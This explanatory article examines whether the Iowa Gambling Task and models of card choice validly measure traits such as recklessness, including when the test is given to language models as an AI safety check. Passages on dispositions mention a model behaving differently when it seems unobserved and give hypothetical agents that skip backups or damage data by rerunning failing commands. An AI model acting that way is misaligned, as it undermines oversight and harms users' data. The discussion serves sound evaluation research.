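# Construct validity of clinical decision tasks used to test AI safety dispositions

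## The Iowa Gambling Task and what it means to measure a disposition

The Iowa Gambling Task is a psychological test in which a player draws cards from four decks. Every card wins play money, some also lose it, and the player has to learn by playing which decks make money over time. Four researchers at the University of Iowa introduced the task in 1994 to detect a kind of brain damage that ordinary tests missed. Patients with this damage scored normally on intelligence and memory tests but made ruinous decisions in their own lives. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) calls it arguably the most popular test of decision-making deficits in clinical groups. Clinicians have had a standardised version since 2007, which covers 13 psychiatric and neurological conditions according to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical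 Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

More recently, researchers have begun to give this game and other clinical tests to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and to read the scores as signs of recklessness, appetite for risk or rigidity. This assumes that the scores measure those traits, which psychologists have debated for three decades with human players. Someone may do badly at the game because they like risk, because they haven't learned which decks lose, or because they are slow to give up a deck that paid well at the start.

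### How the game works

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes the original version of the task. The player sits in front of four decks that look alike and receives a $2,000 loan in imitation banknotes. The experimenter explains that the player will make a long series of choices, one card at a time, should try to make as much profit on the loan as possible, and may switch decks at any time. The experimenter does not say how the decks differ or how long the game will last, and stops it after 100 cards. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty, which the experimenter announces only after the player turns the card over.

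The payoffs follow a preset schedule that the player does not know. The table gives them for the first ten cards of each deck, with the individual losses as Chiu and colleagues list them.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Total won | Total lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
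| C | $50 | five, of $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D but lose money in the long run, while C and D make money. Penalties are frequent in A and C and rare in B and D. At first, each penalty in deck C is $50, which only cancels the $50 win on the same card.

The order of the cards affects what a sensible player could conclude. Someone who had taken the first eight cards of every deck would be $800 up on deck B, $400 up on D, $250 up on C and $150 up on A. Deck B loses money in the long run, but it looks best by a wide margin until its ninth card takes away $1,250. The evidence therefore supports an early preference for deck B, and the game becomes informative only after the penalties have had time to appear.

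Researchers use different versions of the game. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* describes two payoff schemes, which share the totals above but differ in how much the losses in deck C vary. The instructions also differ. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) describes a computerised clinical version in which players get a substantial hint at the outset, that some decks are better than others, and are told that their aim is to lose as little money as possible. The 1994 paper mentions no such hint when it describes what subjects heard, but Moore and colleagues treat the two versions as interchangeable because an earlier comparison found no difference between them.

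The usual result is the net score, the number of cards from the two profitable decks minus the number from the two losing decks:

net score = (C + D) − (A + B)

Over 100 cards, the net score runs from −100 to +100, and a player who chooses at random ends up near zero. A card from C or D gains $25 on average and a card from A or B loses $25, so the expected profit is $25 times the net score. A player with 70 good cards and 30 bad ones has a net score of 40 and an expected profit of $1,000. Many researchers also calculate the score for each block of 20 cards. Moore and colleagues recommend this because players make their early choices under ambiguity, while they are still learning what the decks do, and their later choices between known risks.

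### The patients the game was for

The Iowa group wanted a laboratory test that would detect a deficit already obvious in patients' daily lives. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower and middle part of the front of the brain, can severely impair a person's judgement while leaving intellect intact. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients who had trouble planning a working day and choosing suitable friends, partners and activities, and whose choices lost them money, social standing and the company of family and friends. One patient, E.V.R., had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. E.V.R. also did as well as healthy people when researchers posed social problems and ethical dilemmas in words, and had trouble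 only when required to act.

Bechara and colleagues gave the card game to E.V.R. and six similar patients, to 44 healthy people, and to nine patients with damage in other parts of the brain. They included the last group to check that any deficit came from damage to the ventromedial region and not from brain damage in general. Several patients in that group had memory problems.

Players in every group began by sampling all four decks and going back to A and B. The healthy players then moved to C and D and returned to the losing decks only occasionally. E.V.R. and the other ventromedial patients also tried C and D but kept returning to A and B. On average, the healthy players had positive net scores and the ventromedial patients had negative ones, a difference far larger than chance would produce. Patients with damage elsewhere scored like the healthy group, which makes it hard to attribute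 the result to poor memory or to brain injury in general.

The comparison is strong for such a small study, but the choice of patients limits it. The researchers picked people with both ventromedial damage and a documented history of abnormal decisions. The result therefore shows that the game separates people with a known, severe problem from people without one. It is much weaker evidence of what a low score means in someone whose history is unknown.

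Bechara and colleagues considered three explanations for why the patients kept choosing large wins that led to larger losses. The patients might be too strongly drawn to reward, indifferent to punishment, or unmoved by later consequences of any kind, good or bad. To test these explanations, they reversed the game so that punishment came immediately and reward came later. Immediate punishment now influenced the patients more than delayed reward did, which neither a craving for reward nor an indifference to punishment would explain. In the original game, the patients also avoided a deck for a while after a heavy loss, as healthy players did, and then went back to it. Bechara and colleagues concluded that immediate prospects governed the patients' choices and called the defect a "myopia" for the future.

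The data from the reversed game were unpublished at the time, so readers could not check that step. A larger gap is that all three explanations assume the patients had learned what the decks do and chose badly anyway. The net score would also fall if patients failed to learn from feedback which deck leads to which outcome (contingency learning) or failed to give up a deck that used to pay (reversal learning). The researchers had some reason to discount ignorance, since earlier work had shown that such patients could imagine courses of action and their outcomes as well as anyone. But in that work the experimenters described social situations in words, so the patients did not have to infer the odds from a run of cards.

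### The somatic marker hypothesis

"Myopia" describes what the patients did without explaining it. The 1994 paper offered two possible explanations. The patients may have been unable to hold a picture of the future in mind long enough to reason about it, or they may have held it in mind without anything marking it as good or bad. The Iowa group leaned towards the second explanation, or a mixture of the two. The idea of a missing mark is the core of the somatic marker hypothesis.

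The hypothesis holds that emotion helps people decide. When a choice turns out badly, the brain stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it, such as a sinking stomach or a racing heart. When a similar choice comes up again, some of that state returns as a marker and steers the person away before they carefully weigh costs and benefits. Good outcomes likewise draw the person toward similar choices. According to Damasio, the body need not react, because the brain can reproduce the pattern of a bodily state "as if" the body had changed. A marker can work as a conscious alarm or as a bias the person does not notice. The ventromedial cortex holds the links. Without them, options look nearly equal, and the person must either reason through each one, slowly and with many errors, or choose on impulse.

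On this account, a healthy player comes to feel uneasy about decks A and B, and a ventromedial patient does not. Researchers long disputed whether players need any such feeling, since they might simply know which decks lose. The hypothesis and the test have to be judged separately. The game could be good at detecting poor decision-making even if somatic markers played no part in it, and the hypothesis could be true even if the game measured something else.

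### What would make the score a measure of anything

Psychologists call an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as recklessness, anxiety or intelligence, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the named construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account, which was meant to help with the many attributes that clinicians care about but have no agreed standard for checking a test against.

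They give the example of exam nerves. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). That figure is enough to describe how well the test predicts sweaty palms. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation could have other explanations. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat because they mind failing.

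Further results could decide between the two explanations. In the example, scores correlate at .68 with an established anxiety scale and at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is. This agreement with other measures of the same construct is convergent validity. The scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which counts against ambition as the explanation. This lack of agreement with measures of different constructs is discriminant validity. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts the behaviour outside the test that people care about, such as freezing in an exam.

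A reliable test gives the same result when someone repeats it under equivalent conditions. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. A test can therefore be reliable without being valid. They give the example of a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with the matching subtests of an ordinary mental alertness test at .31 to .48, so the data gave no reason to treat what the test measured as a separate ability.

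By this standard, the 1994 study seems to offer reasonable but incomplete evidence of validity. The gap between patients and healthy players is what Cronbach and Meehl call evidence from group differences, and they expect only a coarse match between group and score. E.V.R.'s perfect performance on the card-sorting test adds a little discriminant evidence, since it suggests that the gambling game measures something the sorting test does not. But every rival explanation of the patients' low scores predicts the same gap, so the gap does not help us choose among them.

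Scores on the task are also hard to interpret because they can change when a person repeats it. Bechara and colleagues tested E.V.R. four times over several months and saw no change, whereas five healthy people who also repeated the task improved. Moore and colleagues summarize later studies of healthy players, which found low to moderate agreement between first and second attempts, because a player who has worked out the decks no longer faces the same problem. Low stability is not necessarily a flaw, since Cronbach and Meehl point out that whether a tester should want stable scores depends on the theory of the construct. But someone who treats the net score as a lasting trait, as "recklessness" implies, needs it to be stable and has to explain why a trait would shift so much with one round of practice.

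Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to the meaning people draw from a score, not to the test itself, and that the score depends on the respondent and the setting as well as the questions. Researchers have to find out whether a meaning carries over to each new population. Decades of work with neurological patients could establish what a net score of −20 means in those patients without showing anything about what it means in a language model.

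A test can mismeasure a construct in two general ways. It may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct. For instance, most uses of the word "reckless" involve possible harm to other people, which a card game with play money cannot cause. A test's scores may also be affected by things unrelated to the construct. Messick gives the example of a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well, which makes their scores too high. Descriptions of the Iowa Gambling Task, including its payoffs, have been in print since 1994, and a model trained on those descriptions might recognise the game and choose decks C and D without learning anything from the cards.

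### Dispositions and capabilities

Recklessness is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) explains the idea with a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile even when it is not breaking, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Measuring its fragility means varying the force of the blow to find the point at which it shatters. A single blow reveals very little about that point, and an average over whichever blows were convenient is not much better.

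They express this generally as a probability, p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π is the features of the situation that help to cause it, and θ is the properties of the system. The tester holds the system fixed, changes π step by step, and records how the probability of v changes. The resulting curve is the measurement, and it shows where the behaviour begins and how steeply its probability rises. It also lets testers compare two systems even if nobody has tested them in identical situations.

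The same scheme separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. Testers can find the limits of a capability by making a task more demanding, for example by adding digits to a multiplication problem until the system gets it wrong. They can reveal what Voudouris and colleagues call a propensity by changing the incentives. For example, whether a model helps with something harmful may depend on how the user justifies the request or whether anyone seems to be watching, though neither makes the task harder. Voudouris and colleagues class both capabilities and propensities as dispositions. When people contrast dispositions with capabilities in everyday speech, they use "disposition" only for propensities, and recklessness is clearly a propensity.

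The Iowa Gambling Task mixes demands on learning and memory with incentives. To score well, a player must work out from noisy feedback which decks lose money, then pass up the larger immediate wins those decks offer. A low net score can come from a failure at either step. The standard game also uses one fixed set of payoffs, so a net score is closer to a single observation than to a curve showing how choices change with the payoffs. The reversed game of 1994 was an improvement because it changed the situation so that the rival explanations predicted different behaviour.

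Voudouris and colleagues argue that most testing of AI systems has the same weakness. They cite a review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for language models), which found that nearly half dealt with phenomena whose definitions were contested or missing. Their remedy requires a theory of which features of a situation matter, and they concede that no mature theory of that kind exists for AI. It also requires a clear statement of which system is under test, because a model by itself may behave quite differently from the same model inside a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. Similarly, a glass in a padded box can survive a fall that would break it on its own.

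### Why safety researchers borrow the game

Three dispositions make the game attractive to people who worry about AI systems acting on their own. Recklessness is a readiness to accept a serious risk for a gain that does not justify it. Neglect of delayed harm means giving a benefit now more weight than a larger harm later. Persistence after bad feedback means continuing a course of action after it starts to produce bad results. A software agent that skips a backup to finish a job sooner might show the first two, and one that reruns a failing command until it has damaged the data would show the third. The 1994 patients showed something roughly like each of these when they chose the expensive decks, seemed unmoved by later losses and went back to decks that had just lost them money.

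A likeness is only a reason to try the test. Recklessness, for example, is hard to isolate with these decks. Risk preference, strictly defined, is a liking or dislike for variable outcomes when the expected values are equal. Here the expected values differ, so a player who prefers A and B might like risk or might be mistaken about what the decks pay.

Borrowing a human task still has advantages. Testers cannot ethically let a system carry out a cyberattack to see whether it would, so Voudouris and colleagues suggest studying harmless tasks that share the relevant structure with dangerous ones and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. They also name cognitive psychology, personality psychology and behavioural economics among the fields that can supply first guesses about which features of a situation matter. A card game in which short-term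 gains hide long-term losses is an obvious candidate because it is harmless, converts easily to text, and has thirty years of human results. They say the hard part is showing that the safe and dangerous tasks share the features that drive behaviour. For the Iowa Gambling Task, that would mean showing that whatever influences a model's choice of deck also influences its decision whether to skip the backup.

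Clinical decision tasks for AI systems have not spread far beyond research papers, and they are not an established part of AI laboratories' safety assessments. The standard way to look for harmful tendencies in AI systems is what Voudouris and colleagues call elicitation. This includes red teaming, in which testers write prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and uplift studies, which measure how much a system helps people do something dangerous.

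## How different strategies earn the same score

The net score depends only on how many good and bad cards a player takes, so two players who take the same number of each get the same score, whatever led them to do it. The payoffs are regular enough that we can work out on paper what different kinds of player would score.

### The decks as gambles

The net outcome of a card is its win minus its penalty. Deck B pays a net $100 on nine cards out of ten and loses a net $1,150 on the other, so its mean is (9 × 100 − 1,150) / 10 = −$25 per card. The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically lie from the mean. Nine of the ten cards lie $125 above it and one lies $1,125 below it, which gives:

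√[(9 × 125² + 1,125²) / 10] = √140,625 = $375

The same calculation for the other decks, using the first ten cards of the 1994 schedule, gives these figures.

| Deck | Net outcomes in ten cards | Mean per card | Standard deviation per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | five of +$100, and one each of −$50, −$100, −$150, −$200 and −$250 | −$25 | $135 |
| B | nine of +$100, one of −$1,150 | −$25 | $375 |
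| C | five of +$50, five of $0 | +$25 | $25 |
| D | nine of +$50, one of −$200 | +$25 | $75 |

If the penalties in deck C vary between $25 and $75 instead of staying at $50, the deck's standard deviation rises to about $30, still the lowest of the four decks.

The decks that make money are also the steadier ones. A player who cares only about average profit takes C and D, while one who cares only about avoiding variability takes C. Both score +100, so we can't tell from a high score whether a player is good at judging value or just avoids variability.

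A test of risk preference must hold expected value constant, and the game does this only when comparing deck A with B or C with D. The net score combines A with B and C with D, so it doesn't change when a player's preference shifts within either pair. Counting the cards from each deck separately helps a little, but the more variable deck in each pair, B or D, is also the one with rare penalties. Someone who favours these decks may enjoy large swings or may dislike frequent penalties.

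These figures also depend on the version of the game. *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence* (Ahn, Vasilev and colleagues, 2014) used a version in which the stakes grow with every ten cards. The net loss on decks A and B starts at $250 per ten cards and reaches $1,000 in the sixth block, while the net gain on C and D grows from $250 to $375. By then a card from A or B loses $100 on average instead of $25, so a player has much stronger evidence to learn from, and a net score of 40 may not mean the same thing as in the original game.

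### Players who follow a fixed rule

The table shows what some simple rules would earn over 100 cards. None of these players learns anything during the game.

| Rule | Cards taken | Net score | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the decks with the highest mean, already knowing the payoffs | any mix of C and D | +100 | +$2,500 |
| Take the least variable deck | all C | +100 | +$2,500 |
| Take deck D every time, whatever happens | all D | +100 | +$2,500 |
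| Alternate between the decks with rare penalties | 50 B, 50 D | 0 | $0 |
| Choose at random | about 25 of each | about 0 | about $0 |
| Take the larger immediate win | any mix of A and B | −100 | −$2,500 |

The player who always takes D might simply prefer that letter. The player who alternates between B and D consistently aims to be penalised as seldom as possible, and gets about 10 penalties in 100 cards, compared with about 30 for a random player. Both score zero, and a tester who saw only their scores would probably conclude that neither had understood the game.

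Scoring each block of 20 cards separately would distinguish some of these players. Someone who learns during the game starts near zero and climbs, while someone who always takes D scores +20 in every block. But a player who already knew the payoffs, such as a language model that recognised the game, would also score +20 in every block.

A slightly stronger taste for risk can change a player's score from +100 to −100. Suppose a player values each deck at its mean plus some fraction k of its standard deviation. When k is zero, C and D tie. When k is between zero and one sixth, the player values D most and scores +100. D and B tie at one sixth, where 25 + 75k equals −25 + 375k. Above that, the player values B most and scores −100.

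What a player counts as a loss can matter just as much. Imagine two players who never work out which decks are profitable. Both start on deck B and move to the next deck after each loss, cycling through C, D and A. One counts every announced penalty as a loss, and so draws about ten cards at a time from B and D and about two from A and C, ending with a score near zero. The other counts a loss only when a card's net outcome is negative. This player leaves B after its ninth card and moves to C, where each $50 penalty only cancels the $50 win. As long as C's penalties stay at $50, the player never sees another net loss and draws the remaining 91 cards from C, for a score of +82.

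### Deck B and the need to reverse

Deck B looks best by a wide margin until its ninth card, which takes its average from a gain of $100 per card to a loss of about $39. A player who preferred deck B on the earlier evidence must now give it up, which is reversal learning.

Suppose two players each sample all four decks eight times. After 32 cards, both have a net score of zero and reasonably prefer B. Each then takes another card from B and loses $1,250. One switches to D for the remaining 67 cards and finishes on +66. The other decides that the penalty was bad luck, stays with B, and finishes on −68. A third player, who leaves B only after three such penalties, would finish on +26 if the penalties came once every ten cards. All three had the same information and the same early preference, and they might have the same attitude to risk. They differ only in how much evidence they need to change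 their minds. One penalty in nine cards is weak evidence, so the player who switches first is not obviously making the best decision.

### Models of the player

The order of a player's choices contains information that the total score leaves out, and psychologists have built formal models to use it. Each model is a small program that plays the game. It estimates what each deck is worth, revises the estimate after every card, and tends to choose decks with high estimates. A few adjustable numbers, called parameters, control how it does this. Researchers look for the parameter values that make a real player's sequence of choices most probable, and interpret those values as properties of the player. Ahn and colleagues want to use these models to separate four causes of poor play: weak learning or memory, too much sensitivity to reward, too little sensitivity to loss, and inconsistent choices.

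The earliest of these models, expectancy-valence, dates from 2002 and has three parameters. One is an attention weight, W, between 0 and 1, which sets how much wins count relative to losses. In the notation of *Orbitofrontal cortex, emotional decision-making and response to cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis*, the utility of a card, meaning its subjective value to the player, is:

u(t) = W · win(t) − (1 − W) · loss(t)

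Here t is the trial number. The average card in A or B wins $100 and loses $125, and the average card in C or D wins $50 and loses $25. By the equation, a player who knows the decks perfectly will prefer A and B whenever W is above two thirds, meaning that wins count more than twice as much as losses. The other two parameters are a learning rate and a consistency parameter. According to *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task* (Ligneul, 2019), the consistency parameter lets choices follow the estimates more closely as the game goes on, or less closely, as might happen when a player loses interest.

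Because this utility is linear, A and B have the same average utility, and so do C and D. The model cannot represent a lasting preference for rare penalties over frequent ones of the same total size, though its successor can.

### Prospect valence learning

The prospect valence learning model takes its utility function from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. It first evaluates the net outcome x(t) of the card:

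u(t) = x(t)^α if x(t) ≥ 0

u(t) = −λ · |x(t)|^α if x(t) < 0

It then updates the expectancy E_j of each deck j, its running estimate of that deck's worth. There are two versions of this step. Under the decay rule, every expectancy shrinks on every trial, and the chosen deck also gains the utility of the new card:

E_j(t+1) = A · E_j(t) + δ_j(t) · u(t)

The term δ_j(t) is 1 for the deck the player has just chosen and 0 for the others. Under the delta rule, only the chosen deck changes, moving part of the way from its old expectancy to the new utility:

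E_j(t+1) = E_j(t) + A · δ_j(t) · [u(t) − E_j(t)]

Finally, the model turns expectancies into the probability of choosing each deck on the next trial:

P(j) = e^(θ·E_j) / (e^(θ·E_A) + e^(θ·E_B) + e^(θ·E_C) + e^(θ·E_D)), where θ = 3^c − 1

That leaves four parameters to estimate. The ranges below come from Ahn and colleagues. Steingroever and colleagues cap α at 1 and λ at 5.

| Parameter | Range | Meaning |
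|---|---|---|
| α, outcome sensitivity | 0 to 2 | Near 0, the size of a win or loss hardly matters. At 1, utility is proportional to money. |
| λ, loss aversion | 0 to 10 | Below 1, losses count less than equal gains. Above 1, they count more. |
| A, memory | 0 to 1 | Under the decay rule, the share of each old expectancy that survives a trial. Under the delta rule, the weight of the newest outcome. |
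| c, consistency | 0 to 5 | At 0, choices are random. At high values, the player nearly always takes the deck with the highest expectancy. |

The utility function alone can decide a player's score. For a player who knows the decks perfectly, with α = 0.5, payoffs in units of $100, and λ = 1 so that gains and losses count equally, the average utility of a card is −0.09 for A, 0.56 for B, 0.35 for C and 0.49 for D. This player prefers B because, with α at 0.5, a loss of $1,150 weighs only about 3.4 times as much as a gain of $100, although it is 11.5 times as large. If λ is 2, the utility of B falls to 0.22, while C and D tie at 0.35. A player who always takes the deck with the highest average utility therefore scores −100 when λ is 1 and +100 when λ is 2, with the same knowledge and memory.

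A player who uses the decay rule with α = 0.5, λ = 2, A = 0.8 and c = 0.5 illustrates how the updating works. For this player, θ is 3^0.5 − 1, or about 0.73. All expectancies start at zero, so each deck has a 25% chance of being chosen first.

On trial 1 the player happens to take B and wins $100. The outcome x and its utility are both 1. The expectancy of B becomes 0.8 × 0 + 1 = 1, while the other decks stay at 0. In the choice equation, B contributes e^0.73, or 2.08, and each other deck contributes 1, so the chance of choosing B again is 2.08 / 5.08, or 41%.

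On trial 2 the player takes B again and wins another $100. B's expectancy becomes 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 1.8, and the chance of a third card from B rises to 55%. After eight straight wins from B, its expectancy is 4.16 and the chance of a ninth card from B is 88%.

The ninth card brings the penalty. The net outcome is −11.5 and its utility is −2 × √11.5, or −6.78. The expectancy of B drops to 0.8 × 4.16 − 6.78 = −3.45, and the chance of choosing it falls to 3%. If the player then takes D and wins $50, which has a utility of 0.71, the chances of choosing each deck on the following trial are 44% for D, 26% each for A and C, and 3% for B.

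Meanwhile, the expectancy of B has risen from −3.45 to −2.76, although the player has learned nothing new about it, because the decay rule moves a negative expectancy toward zero even without new evidence. Under the delta rule with A = 0.2, the same nine cards would take the expectancy of B to 0.83 and then to −0.69, where it would stay until the player tried the deck again.

### What the parameter A means

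Under the decay rule, A is the fraction of an outcome's weight that a player retains from one trial to the next. An outcome from k trials ago keeps A^k of its original weight, so with A = 0.8, an outcome from five trials ago has 33% of the weight of the latest one. Under the delta rule, A is a learning rate, so a higher value gives older outcomes less weight. With A = 0.8, the outcome a player got from a deck five choices of that deck ago has 0.03% of the weight of the latest one.

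Retention affects how long a player avoids a deck after a loss. In the example, ten trials away from deck B bring its expectancy from −3.45 up to −0.37. An otherwise identical player with A = 0.4 would react more strongly to the penalty, with the expectancy falling to −6.12, but it would recover to −0.39 after only three trials. This player might look reckless to an observer for going back so soon to a deck that had just cost $1,250, but in the model the player is only forgetting the loss faster.

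The labels in the literature obscure this difference. Ahn and colleagues warn that A has a different meaning under each rule, but they introduce it for the decay rule as "recency parameter/learning rate". *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, which describes widely used software for fitting these models, lists it as a "decay rate", which sounds as though a high value means fast forgetting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, fitted the decay version to language models and people, and called A a learning rate. They correctly interpreted the language models' higher values as heavier reliance on accumulated outcomes, but added that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly. Their equation implies that the language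 models did so, since the weights become more even as A approaches 1.

Under the decay rule, expectancies are also running totals, not averages, so a deck that keeps paying becomes more attractive each time the player takes it, while the expectancy of an equally good deck that the player ignores fades towards zero. Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013), in *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation*, point out that this mixes up sticking with the same deck and choosing the deck with the highest expected value. Their value-plus-perseverance model gives each tendency its own term, with the perseverance term tracking the player's tendency to stay after gains and after losses. The model needs eight parameters.

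### Frequency, habit and curiosity

The outcome-representation learning model takes a different approach to rare penalties. Instead of bending the utility function, it keeps separate records of how much each deck pays and how often it pays. Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*, give the value of a deck as a sum:

V = EV + β_f · EF + β_p · PS

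EV is the expected amount of money, EF is the expected frequency of gains, and PS records how recently the player chose the deck. The model has five parameters: a learning rate for outcomes of zero or more, another for net losses, a weight β_f on the frequency of gains, a weight β_p on sticking with earlier choices, and a decay parameter K that controls how quickly the player forgets those choices. When a deck pays out, the model slightly lowers its estimate of how often the other three do. Since B and D both give a net gain on nine cards out of ten, a player with a large β_f is drawn to both, much like the player in the table who alternates between them.

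Ligneul objects that this design is economically implausible because the player never combines the size and probability of a reward into a single expectation. Ligneul also noticed that the earlier models had all overlooked curiosity. Players often try all four decks in four consecutive trials. If they chose at random, they would do this in 9.4% (4! / 4⁴) of four-trial blocks, but 504 healthy people did so in 11.1%. Shuffling the order of each person's own choices gives a fairer comparison, because it keeps their preferences for particular decks, and the pattern appeared in only 6.0% of the shuffled blocks. Players did this most often in the first 20 to 30 trials.

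Drawing once from each of the four decks adds nothing to the net score, since two of the decks are good and two are bad. Someone who explores this way for 20 cards and then draws only from good decks scores +80, 20 points less than someone who always chooses deck D. The best players in Ligneul's data explored this way less than average, but so did the worst, who were probably stuck on bad decks.

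The value plus sequential exploration model gives each deck two weights. The exploitation weight works much like an expectancy under the decay rule, except that the model applies the power function to the win and the penalty separately and has no loss-aversion parameter. The exploration weight doesn't depend on money won or lost. It drops to zero when the player chooses the deck, then moves towards a personal exploration bonus, φ, at a rate set by another parameter. If φ is 1 and the rate is 0.5, the weight of an unchosen deck goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88 over three trials. The model adds the two weights and chooses among the decks as before. A player with a negative φ avoids unfamiliar decks.

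Ligneul used the model to reanalyse an earlier study in which 90 younger and 63 older adults performed equally well on the game. The two groups appear to have reached the same score in different ways. The older adults forgot outcomes faster, with an average retention of 0.44 against 0.55 for the younger adults, but they chose more consistently and had a smaller exploration bonus. A count that doesn't require the model supports the difference in exploration, since the older adults went through all four decks in a row 10.5% of the time and the younger adults 16.5%. The differences in memory and consistency are less certain because they depend on the model.

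### How far to trust the parameters

Researchers can test a model of a player's choices in two ways. In a test of fit, they use the model to predict each choice from everything the player has done so far. In a simulation, they use the model with its estimated parameters to generate a whole game, without using the player's actual choices as input. Fit is the easier test because people often repeat their last choice, so a model that predicts repetition will often be right even if it doesn't correctly explain why they made that choice.

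A model can fit a set of choices and still fail to reproduce them in simulation. *Absolute performance of reinforcement-learning models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (2014) compared the expectancy-valence model with the decay and delta versions of the prospect valence learning model. All three fitted two idealised sets of choices acceptably, but only the delta version could generate those patterns in simulation, and the result held in five published data sets. Yet earlier comparisons cited by Ahn and colleagues consistently found that the decay rule fitted better. The stickiness that Worthy and colleagues identified may explain why, since it helps predict the next choice even if it does not describe how people value the decks.

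The delta version also has a serious gap. Steingroever and colleagues tried 60 values of each of its four parameters in every combination, nearly 13 million in all, and simulated 100 players for each. The model could produce a preference for the good decks or for the decks with rare losses, but not the preference for both bad decks, A and B, that some people show. Only 18 of 394 healthy players took at least 65% of their cards from A and B, so a model can miss this pattern and still describe most healthy people well. But the Iowa group designed the game to detect this pattern. In a separate test, the researchers used experimental manipulations that each aimed to change one parameter, which checks more directly whether a parameter measures what its name suggests. The manipulations worked for three of the four parameters.

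Parameter recovery tests whether researchers could find the right parameter values even if the model were true. Ligneul fitted each model to all 504 people, used the resulting parameters to simulate 504 artificial players, and refitted the model to their choices. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of estimates, averaged over each model's parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Mean correlation | Lowest and highest |
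|---|---|---|---|
| Expectancy-valence | 3 | .76 | .66 to .83 |
| Prospect valence learning, decay rule | 4 | .79 | .51 to .94 |
| Prospect valence learning, delta rule | 4 | .71 | .50 to .86 |
| Value-plus-perseverance | 8 | .70 | .41 to .94 |
| Outcome-representation learning | 5 | .77 | .65 to .89 |
| Value plus sequential exploration | 5 | .81 | .67 to .95 |

The average correlations look respectable, but the estimates of loss aversion were poor. They correlated with the true values at .55 in the delta version of prospect valence learning and .48 in value-plus-perseverance, so they captured only about a quarter of the variation. In the decay version, the correlation for outcome sensitivity was only .52, and Ligneul suspects that loss aversion interfered with the estimate. This is a problem for measuring recklessness, because indifference to losses is the part of the model closest to it.

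One possible reason is that different parameter values can produce the same utilities. A strongly loss-averse player with α = 0.5 and λ = 2 gives a $100 win a utility of 1 and the $1,150 loss a utility of −6.78. So does a player with α = 0.8 and λ = 0.96, who is not loss-averse at all. Deck B therefore cannot distinguish them, however many cards they take from it. Only the smaller amounts in the other decks can, and 100 noisy choices in total may not provide enough evidence.

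Estimates for individual players are therefore less trustworthy than group averages, where some of the errors cancel. But group results can also depend on the choice of model. Ahn and colleagues fitted three models to data from 38 people with a history of amphetamine dependence, 43 with a history of heroin dependence and 48 healthy controls. The heroin group showed reduced loss aversion under all three. The amphetamine group looked like the controls under value-plus-perseverance, the model that fitted best. It showed raised sensitivity to reward under the decay version of prospect valence learning, which fitted second best but did better than value-plus-perseverance in simulation. The heroin result is more convincing because it does not depend on which of the three models is right, although they all share the same utility function.

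Model parameters may be more stable over time than the score. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues tested 50 undergraduates, 46 of whom repeated the game about a month later. The proportion of good cards correlated at .37 between sessions, while the parameters of the outcome-representation model correlated at .64 to .82. Part of this gain comes from the statistical method, which estimated both sessions together and pulled each person's two values towards each other to correct for measurement error. The higher figures therefore estimate how stable the underlying traits are, and a tester who scored a single session should not expect the same precision.

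Steingroever and colleagues note in their review that models of this kind predict the next choice better than a simple baseline, that parameters from one learning task can help to predict performance on another, and that the models improve predictions of whether someone is a chronic cannabis user. They also conclude that which model performs best depends on the data set and the measure of success. Later work has not settled which model is best. Dai, Kerestes and colleagues (2015), in *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks*, developed another model, aiming for more consistent parameters across two similar games. In *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, outcome-representation learning had the best fit among the models tested on a virtual-reality version of the game.

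In Ligneul's own comparison, the value plus sequential exploration model scored best on every measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. But when simulating whole games, it matched only 42.5% of people's choices, where guessing would match 25%. It also reproduced well under half of the behaviour that inspired it, with 1,993 rounds of all four decks against 5,247 in the real data.

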